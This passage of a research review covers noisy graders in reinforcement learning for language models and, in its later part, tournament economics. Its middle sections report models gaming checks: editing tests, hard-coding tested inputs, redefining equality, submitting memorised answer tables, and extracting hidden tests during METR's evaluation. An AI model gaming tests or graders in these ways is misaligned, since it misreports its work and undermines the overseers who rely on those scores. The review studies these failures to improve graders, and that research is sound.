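Flipping every grade in a group reverses the advantages but doesn't change their size. Flipping individual grades also mixes up the ranking within the group and usually increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If rewards are pass-or-fail and the model solves a task 90% of the time, flipping whole groups at 10% noise leaves the average advantage gap between correct and incorrect answers at 80% of its clean value, while flipping individual grades reduces it to 62%. This may explain the pattern in the table, but Plesner and colleagues warn that the algebra alone doesn't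 show which kind of noise produces the better model.

When errors affect whole groups of answers, equal error rates can have different effects. If a single random decision reverses the rewards in 30% of groups, the model learns in the wrong direction from those groups. Now suppose each group is instead subject to two independent errors, each with a 30% chance. One fails every answer that would have passed, and the other passes every answer that would have failed. Both occur in 9% of groups, which reverses the rewards. Exactly one occurs in another 42%, so all the answers in the group get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The average training signal is 40% of its normal strength in both cases, but it varies less in the second. Swapping the false positive and false negative rates in the second case doesn't change the signal at all, so Plesner and colleagues' runs with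 unequal rates can't show which type of error is worse.

Their evidence is also limited because most comparisons between noise patterns rest on one or two runs per setting. There are only 90 validation tasks, and the confidence intervals cover differences between training runs but not the uncertainty from using so few tasks. The best scores are also subject to the winner's curse, and the researchers had no separate test set that could reveal the inflation. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the best scores were 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30% noise, but each result came from a single run.

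### Replacing the tests with a model

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with another model as the grader. The grader read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader, compared with 0.900 for clean grading.

Both graders recognised more than 90% of the passes in the answers they saw, but a larger share of the weaker grader's accepted results were wrong. In training with the weaker grader, the real score peaked early and then fell to 0.652 while the grader's scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with learned reward models. This decline would be surprising if the errors were purely random and J were positive. But there was only one run per grader, and the two graders scored different models' answers as training went on, so the experiment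 can't show how much of the loss came from the number of errors and how much from their kind.

### Can a model learn from wrong rewards?

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained with random rewards, and also when rewarded for wrong answers. If J determined everything, random rewards could not have improved the model, and rewards for wrong answers would have made it worse. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, random rewards raised the model's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewards for matching a wrong answer raised it by about 24 points.

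Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that these findings are invalid because some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Shao and colleagues had built their wrong answer key from the model's mistakes on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and sometimes the automatic checker failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 models, a symbolic checker and manual checks of samples to remove 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

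They then trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the cleaned set. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH500 than it did after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required box. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had more.

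The correct answers hidden in the data explain only part of what Shao and colleagues found. The model finished about 5 points below one trained on correct answers with their original data, and 9 points below with the cleaned data. The hidden correct answers also can't explain the gains from random rewards, which don't depend on an answer key. Shao and colleagues gave each answer a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, whether it was right or wrong, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) does the same with a probability of 50%.

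In their random condition, Zhu and Kang instead replaced the correct answer to each problem with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000. The model trained on these answers scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. A coin toss is equally likely to reward correct and wrong answers, so its J is zero. A random answer key rejects nearly every correct answer and rewards the occasional wrong answer that matches, so its J is slightly negative. The two results are therefore consistent.

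The choice of model matters too. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. The review describes three competing explanations:

- Clipping can push a model towards habits it already has, even if the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it on these problems.
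- The model may have seen the benchmark during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards brought stable gains.
- The effect may depend on how strong the model is, because the push from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal and some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

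*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training on spurious rewards makes the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's answers are, and that less variety can also leave the model stuck on poor solutions. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, a higher MATH500 score is weak evidence that random rewards teach mathematics.

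A wrong answer key rejects every correct answer, so J can't be positive, and the formula predicts a decline. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of a reward. Only answers in the required format can match the key, so the model can learn the format from wrong answers. This would explain why rewarding wrong answers worked about as well as rewarding the format alone.

### New errors and repeated errors

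Different kinds of error may explain why the results of Plesner and colleagues also seem to conflict with those of Zhu and Kang. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a task came up, which is noise in the strict sense. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers stayed the same throughout training, so the model was pushed towards the same mistake in every pass. That is systematic error for each affected problem, even if the errors look random across the whole dataset.

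Suppose a quarter of the rewards are wrong. If the errors are drawn at random each time an answer is graded, J (the chance that a correct answer is rewarded minus the chance that an incorrect one is) is 0.5 on every task, and training pushes the model towards correct answers on all of them. If instead a quarter of the tasks have a wrong answer key, J is zero or negative on those tasks and 1 on the rest, and training for longer doesn't correct the mistakes.

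The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The figures for low noise levels don't establish this, because a 1.5-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance on benchmarks of 500 problems or fewer.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses from human errors in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its examples, found errors in 372 of them, and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and the corrected versions. The models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set. This result is more practical because real datasets contain such errors, but it comes from a set in which 62% of the examples were wrong.

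### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the grader is wrong, the training program can take this into account. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward with

(observed reward − false positive rate)/(1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

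The correction divides by J, which is 0.7 when the grader has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. A pass then counts as 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a fail as −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, just as with a perfect grader. If J is small, however, the correction multiplies the noise along with the signal. It also works poorly if the developer overestimates the error rates.

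The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives each passing answer a weight equal to that rate, here 0.2, and each failing answer a weight of that rate minus 1, here −0.8. The average weight is zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely. In Cai and colleagues' tests, moderate errors in the estimated rate made little difference.

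A small language model can help estimate the false negative rate during training by rechecking a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 40 of 100 answers, and the model rechecks 12 of the other 60 and finds two correct. This suggests that about 10 of the 60 are correct, so the checker rejected about 10 of 50 correct answers, a false negative rate of 20%. The estimate assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that the model's rechecks are accurate.

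The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks when the errors came from a real rule-based checker.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Checker plus rechecking | Checker plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
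| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction improved on the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Simply accepting the answers that the second model approved did worse than the checker alone for three of the four models.

It isn't clear why the correction helps. If error rates are uniform, uncorrected rewards push the model in the right direction on average but with J times the strength, so a larger step size would have the same average effect as the backward correction. Applying that correction before GRPO computes advantages would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any shift or rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected values directly into the update. This means their corrected and uncorrected runs also differ in how the rewards are scaled, and some of the gain may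 come from the scaling.

In another test, they made the errors depend on the format of the answer. The simulated grader accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The decline is hard to explain with J, which was at least 0.35 for every format. One possible reason is that the simulation always graded the same answer to a problem the same way, so a wrong answer that passed once would pass every time.

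Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on their own data and found no consistent benefit, even though they supplied the true error rate for the mathematics problems. With half the answer keys wrong, the correction and four other modified versions of GRPO all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. Models trained with the forward correction on the original BIRD examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected examples. In such data the false negative rate is close to 100% on tasks with a wrong key and close to zero on the rest, so a correction based on the average rate is wrong for both groups.

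## When does a system learn to exploit the errors of its grader?

A system can learn to exploit a grader's errors even if the grader is rarely wrong. The grader's average error rate depends on which answers the system gives, and training changes those answers. If the grader reliably rewards one unusual mistake, the system will make that mistake more often, and the grader's error rate will rise.

### An example with three kinds of answer

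Suppose 40% of a system's answers are correct at the start, and the grader accepts 80% of them. Another 59% are ordinary wrong answers, and the grader accepts 5% of those. The remaining 1% are wrong answers that exploit an error in the grader, and it accepts 95% of them. The grader therefore accepts 6.5% of all wrong answers, so J is 0.80 − 0.065 = 0.735. If every wrong answer had the same chance of being accepted, training with that J would steadily improve the system.

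Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Wrong but fools the grader | Accepted by the grader | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 59.0% | 1.0% | 35.9% | 0.735 |
| 1 | 89.1% | 8.2% | 2.6% | 74.2% | 0.531 |
| 2 | 96.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 80.1% | −0.024 |
| 10 | 87.8% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 81.8% | −0.150 |
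| 22 | 47.7% | 0.0% | 52.3% | 87.8% | −0.150 |
| 40 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% | −0.150 |

Accuracy reaches 96% in two rounds because ordinary wrong answers almost disappear. Most of the remaining wrong answers are exploits, so J turns negative and accuracy starts to fall. The ratio of exploits to correct answers grows by 19% per round (0.95/0.80), and exploits become more common than correct answers in round 22. The share of answers the grader accepts rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the system was steadily improving.

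This example is an illustration, not a model of GRPO, which compares answers within a group and adjusts parameters that all tasks share. The exploit takes over here only because the grader accepts exploits at a higher rate than correct answers. If it accepted every exploit and every correct answer, the ratio of exploits to correct answers would stay at 1 to 40 and accuracy would level off at 97.6%. Rejecting correct answers can therefore encourage reward hacking, even though the rejections don't themselves reward the exploit.

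### What a safe score would require

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally defined when a substitute score, or proxy, is safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot's owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

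Their main theorem covers systems that can choose at random, with any probabilities. For such systems, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all behaviours as equal. Even the two-room reward is then hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. If it instead cleans only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1 but its true reward falls to 1.

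A grader with uniform random errors passes this strict test if J is positive. The average score it gives a behaviour is the false positive rate plus J times the behaviour's true score, so the ranking of behaviours stays the same. The ranking can change if some wrong answers are more likely to pass than others.

The theorem doesn't imply that training will find an exploit. A proxy is hackable in the theorem's sense if it ranks any two behaviours in the wrong order, however small the difference. One of the two may be excellent behaviour that the proxy scores poorly and that training would probably never reach. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they prove that useful unhackable proxies exist when the system has only a finite set of possible behaviours.

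### Which errors training finds

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding errors to an exact grader. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

False positives that followed a pattern did more harm. When the grader accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then got the same reward, and learning stalled. In other runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy was 85.6% with an exact grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

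When the model exploited "Certainly", it put the word at the start of its answer and still worked through the sum. When it exploited "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the result instead of working through the sum. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the pattern and on how much more reward the pattern earned than other answers. The false positive rate at the start did not predict the outcome.

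It also matters whether the same exploit works on many tasks. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, which let them calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the false positive rate constant.

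Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the grader accepted. After training, their share was 2.5% if each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 16.0% if all 64 problems had the same one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. When problems share parameters, accepting an answer on one makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The difference between the two cases disappeared when every problem had its own parameters.

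The 16.0% is an average of ten runs, one of which collapsed, and the median run ended slightly below its starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the share of exploits rose by 60 percentage points when every problem had the same exploit. Exploits shared by many problems did better in every setting where training was stable, but whether they became more or less common depended on the settings.

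### Training on weak tests

Those experiments used artificial errors, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied real ones, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a replacement set (about 105 per task), with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests.

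The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on ability. On tasks not used in training, the model trained on the larger test sets scored 0.20 points higher, with an upper 95% limit of 0.75 points for the difference. Wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded programs throughout training, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same faults. Training seems to have preserved the model's existing mistakes without making them more common.

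Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the replacement tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The rest included correct programs that the replacement tests had rejected. Two other model families gave similar results. This is good evidence that leaky tests can be harmless, but it covers only short tasks and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Longer tasks leave more room for a program to pass its tests without working. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the task description required. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs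 as its compiler.

The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. But a model can produce this gap either by cheating or by trying and failing to make the parts of the program work together. Weaker models are probably worse at building large programs, which may be why they had larger gaps.

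### Answers that fool model graders

Model graders can have much simpler weaknesses. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases in place of answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. When a model trained against a vulnerable grader, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

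In another experiment in the review, the model found the weakness without help. Five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and this behavior became entrenched within about 170 steps. The other five did not, so a grader that seems safe in one run can fail in another.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating more directly, by changing the tests of coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so that any program that passes must have cheated. Leading models often passed, and stronger models generally cheated more, the reverse of the *SpecBench* pattern. The two results are compatible, because a stronger model may need to cheat less often but be better at it when no honest solution exists. According to the summary in *Truthgate* (2026), models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or redefined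 the comparison operator so that a wrong result counted as equal to the right one.

Ordinary benchmarks contain some tasks that are impossible by accident. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, some tests require a function name that the task never states. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, EvilGenie, that hacking was more common on ambiguous tasks with faulty checks or wrong expected answers. In the paper's own small experiments, agents faked missing software packages less often when told not to, but did not stop entirely.

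Training that rewards exploits may also affect behaviour elsewhere. *SpecGuard* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reward hacking learned in training led to broader misbehaviour, including interference with safety mechanisms. Zhang notes that programs that merely pass weak tests look like honest attempts, so training on them may not have this effect.

Models can also pick up hacking from examples. *Checking the Checkers* covers a study in which six models trained on transcripts, 1.2% of which contained hacking, before reinforcement learning. Two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the transcripts also learned to hack, but their real performance plateaued rather than collapsed. These samples are too small to show that the transcripts made hacking more common.

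### When cheating makes a score unreadable

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on others it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests.

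| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. More runs would reduce the random error within each row but wouldn't show which row to use. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts also affects the estimate, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

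METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and the lowest estimate fits that judgment best. About a year earlier, cheating was too rare to matter this much. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* quotes METR's finding that 1 to 2% of attempts by OpenAI's o3 included some form of reward hacking.

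### Is robustness to random errors reassuring?

Neural networks can learn from very noisy labels, such as handwritten digits with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Optimists about AI safety infer that mistakes in human ratings should slightly reduce performance rather than cause a disaster. Pessimists reply that human mistakes are systematic, so a system that learns to predict ratings will also learn to predict the mistakes, and one that optimises for high ratings will search for cases where the mistakes are in its favour. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

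The digit result doesn't refute the pessimists' view. It holds only when the correct label is the most common one, which isn't the case where most raters make the same mistake. A system in reinforcement learning also chooses its own answers, while a digit classifier can't choose which images it sees. In the three-answer example, a fault that affects 1% of answers would barely hurt a classifier, but reinforcement learning raises the share of affected answers from 1% to 96%.

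A better reason for optimism is that a language model, unlike the robot, doesn't learn from scratch. It first learns from human text, and a KL penalty can keep it close to that behaviour. This offers some protection against exploits that the model almost never produces at the start. Making a behaviour universal takes a KL divergence of about 21 nats if its starting probability is one in a billion, but only 4.6 if it starts at 1%, which is less than the divergence from picking the best of 1,000 answers. Stock openings and flattery are common in human text, so a penalty loose enough to allow useful learning may not prevent them.

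Robustness to random errors is therefore weak evidence of robustness to regular ones. But regular errors don't always lead to collapse, as Zhang's experiment shows. It is still unclear how often real graders wrongly reward something that a capable model can easily find, and most training experiments have used small models.

### Better tests and graders

Adding tests helps most if developers know where the faults are. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Across tasks, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how often training later rewarded wrong programs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that repairing the 18 worst test sets would remove about half of these false rewards. It also reports that, in another study, strengthening the graders of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%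 without reducing task success.

Removing more errors is not always better. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. They recommend first fixing the grader's errors on wrong answers that the model already gives on many tasks. New tests can also introduce false negatives. In one study in the review, 61.9% of the tests written by language models wrongly rejected the reference solution.

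Another approach is to look for conflicts between a task's description and its tests before training. SpecGuard translates both into formal logic and tries to prove that no program can satisfy them together. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) weakened an exact grader in seven ways and reported that an audit of the grader, combined with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would follow.

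Developers can also train a model grader to reject known exploits. In one experiment in the review, this reduced the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original grader. A new search still found short texts that the improved graders accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine independent graders each accept an exploit 10% of the time, a majority accepts it less than once in 1,000 attempts. But *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models together provide only about as much information as two independent graders, because their errors are correlated. In that study, more complex ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Neither of the combination methods in the review had been tested in reinforcement learning.

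### Re-estimating error rates during training

A grader's error rates can change as the system improves. In one study in the review, a grader without an answer key went from accepting 32% of wrong answers to accepting 83% as the model writing them became stronger.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used a model as the grader, which judged from the final screenshot whether an agent had completed its task. They set aside a third of their own tasks to estimate the grader's error rates once, before training, then applied the backward correction, which divides by J. The table shows success rates for agents trained separately for each operating system.

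| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 points on average, but only 1.4 to 2.0 points when one agent was trained for all three systems. The paper gives no error bars, and some of the gain may come from the change in reward size. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the error rates may drift during training and suggest estimating them separately for each type of task.

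Regular re-estimation would detect the drift but would not fix errors that depend on the kind of answer. In the three-answer example, a correction based on the starting rates gives correct answers an average reward of 1 and exploits 1.2, so training would still favor exploits. If the developer re-estimates the rates after ten rounds, J is −0.15, and dividing by it reverses the ranking. Correct answers then average 1 and exploits 0, but ordinary wrong answers average 6, so training would make those more common again.

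Fresh estimates are more useful for detecting exploits. If the developer carefully checked 100 accepted answers, about 4 would be exploits after two rounds and 14 after ten. A trusted grader can also replace the faulty one for some training steps, but it may have to do so often. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using the exact grader every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau in learning into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty grader.

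## How does a noisy ranking change the effort and risk-taking of competitors?

People and firms competing for a ranking can change their results by working harder or taking more risk. If luck largely decides who comes first, extra work is worth less, so a noisier ranking can change true scores as well as observed ones. Economists study these choices with models of tournaments, in which rewards depend on rank rather than absolute output. These models describe competitors who choose how hard to try, so they apply more directly to the people and firms that build AI systems than to the systems themselves.

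### Effort and near ties

The standard model comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Two equally able workers choose their effort without knowing each other's choice, and each produces

output = effort + luck.

Each worker's luck averages zero and is independent of the other's. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, however narrow the margin. The prize spread is W₁ − W₂. Errors in measuring output affect effort in the same way as luck, because the prizes depend only on recorded output.

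Extra effort pays off only when it turns a narrow loss into a win. If both workers try equally hard, the gap between their outputs is just the difference in their luck. Let g(0) be the height of that difference's distribution at zero, which measures how likely a near tie is. Raising effort by a small amount *d* changes the result if the rival would have won by less than *d*, and the chance of this is about g(0) × *d*. In those cases the worker gains the prize spread, so it is worth adding effort until

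marginal cost of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.282/σ. Suppose the cost of effort is half the square of the effort, so that the marginal cost equals the effort. With a prize spread of 100, each worker's effort is about 2.8 if σ is 10 and 1.4 if σ is 20, so doubling the noise halves the effort.

Since both workers try equally hard, luck alone decides who wins, but the competition still raises the output of both. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. The president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone who hopes to get the job.

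The formula fails if there is too little noise, which in this example means σ below about 2.8. With σ at 2, it gives an effort of 14.1, which costs nearly 100. A worker who gives up saves that cost and loses only an even chance of winning an extra 100, so neither worker would choose that much effort. Lazear and Rosen conclude that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor".

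### The cost of a larger prize spread

If the noise doubles, an employer can keep effort the same by doubling the prize spread. In Lazear and Rosen's model, competition between employers leads to a spread of V/g(0), where V is the value of one unit of output and g(0) is the probability density at zero of the difference between two workers' noise. The marginal cost of effort then equals V, as it would if the employer paid V for each unit, so the two forms of pay lead to the same effort, provided workers care only about their average income.

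However, the gamble can be large. If V is 2.82 and σ is 10, each worker's effort is 2.82 and average pay is about 8, but the winner receives 58 and the loser pays 42. If σ rises to 20, the spread between winner and loser must rise from 100 to 200 to produce the same effort, so the winner receives 108 and the loser pays 92. Lazear and Rosen compare this to two workers who each pay an entrance fee and then compete for the total.

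Risk-averse workers want higher average pay to accept a bigger gamble. For moderate stakes, the extra pay they want grows roughly with the square of the stake. A worker who would pay 5 to avoid a coin toss for 50 would pay about 20 to avoid one for 100. Once the noise is large enough, accepting less effort may cost the employer less than continuing to widen the gap between winners' and losers' pay.

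Even so, Lazear and Rosen show that some risk-averse workers prefer to be paid by rank. One possible reason is that luck that affects everyone equally doesn't change their ranks. For example, a recession that lowers two salespeople's sales equally reduces their commissions but doesn't change which of them sold more.

### Which kinds of noise lower effort

Raising the variance of the noise doesn't always lower effort. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that, among equally able competitors, effort falls for every number of competitors and every set of prizes if and only if the noise becomes more dispersed. This means that no two percentiles of the noise move closer together and some move further apart. Doubling every error meets this condition, as does raising the standard deviation of normally distributed noise.

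The counterexample uses two distributions of errors between −1 and 1. In one, errors near zero are the most common, and the variance is 1/6. In the other, errors near −1 and 1 are the most common, and the variance is 1/2. If only the winner gets a prize, competitors in a contest of two or three exert the same effort under both distributions. If the cost of effort also rises with its square, competitors in a contest of four exert about 16% more effort under the higher-variance distribution, and those in a contest of ten exert more than twice as much.

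This is because a competitor must beat its luckiest rival. With many rivals, the luckiest one's error is probably near the top of the range, so the chance of a near tie depends on how common errors are there. The second distribution has many errors near the top, which makes near ties for first place more likely.

More noise can also raise effort when competitors differ in ability. Suppose ability adds directly to output, so one worker can lead even when both try equally hard. The marginal cost of effort then equals the prize spread multiplied by the height of the luck distribution at the ability gap, rather than at zero. The table gives the resulting effort for a prize spread of 100 and luck that follows a bell curve.

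| Gap in ability | Effort if σ is 10 | Effort if σ is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With a gap of 30 between the workers and little noise, the result is nearly certain, and neither has much reason to try. More noise gives the weaker worker a better chance of winning, so both have more reason to try. In this model both always exert the same effort, because a near tie gives each of them the same reward for trying a little harder.

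### The number of competitors

Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, found that when more people compete for a single prize, each competitor's effort can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how the noise is distributed. If errors are spread evenly over a range, for example, adding competitors doesn't change individual effort.

Total effort depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that an error is about a given size if it is at least that large. If the burden of effort rises with its square, adding competitors raises total effort when the hazard rate increases with the size of the error, as with a bell curve, and lowers it when the hazard rate decreases, as with the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution.

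When errors follow a bell curve, total effort equals the prize spread divided by σ, times the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. This average also determines the winner's curse among equal systems. The table uses a prize spread of 100 and a σ of 10 for the bell curve. For the Pareto distribution, the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*².

| Competitors | Effort of each, bell curve | Total effort, bell curve | Total effort, Pareto (relative to two competitors) |
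|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 25.1 | 17% |

When noise is heavy-tailed, someone in a large field almost always gets so lucky that slightly more effort from the others would not change who wins. An organiser who wants the most total effort should therefore limit the number of entrants.

### Prizes when the noise is unknown

These results are hard to use if the organiser doesn't know how the noise is distributed. *Robust Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2026) looks for the prizes that give the highest effort under the worst-case noise distribution. It assumes only an upper limit on the noise's entropy, a measure of how widely the noise spreads. Without a limit of this kind, the noise could be so large that effort would fall to almost nothing whatever the prizes.

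An organiser who knows the noise distribution should usually give equal prizes to several top ranks and nothing to the rest. This concentrates the incentive at one cutoff, so it fails if near ties are rare there. A scheme that is robust to not knowing the distribution spreads the incentive across the ranks by giving something to everyone except the last competitor, with a distinct top prize.

In a very large tournament, the robust prize for a competitor who beats a share *z* of the others is −log(1 − *z*) times the average prize. The median competitor gets 0.69 times the average, the one at the 90th percentile gets 2.3 times, and the one at the 99th percentile gets 4.6 times. These prizes are still very unequal because few competitors reach the highest ranks, so large increases in the prize from one of those ranks to the next add little to the total prize money.

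Giving the whole prize to the winner can reduce competitors' effort. With quadratic effort costs, the worst-case loss could be as high as 35.5% with four competitors and 98.9% with ten, compared with the robust prizes an organiser would choose to prepare for the worst possible noise. These figures are upper limits, so they don't show how much effort a typical winner-take-all contest loses.

### Tullock contests

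Gordon Tullock's model of 1980 puts the noise into the formula for winning. If two competitors exert efforts *x* and *y*, the first wins with probability

*x*^*r*/(*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

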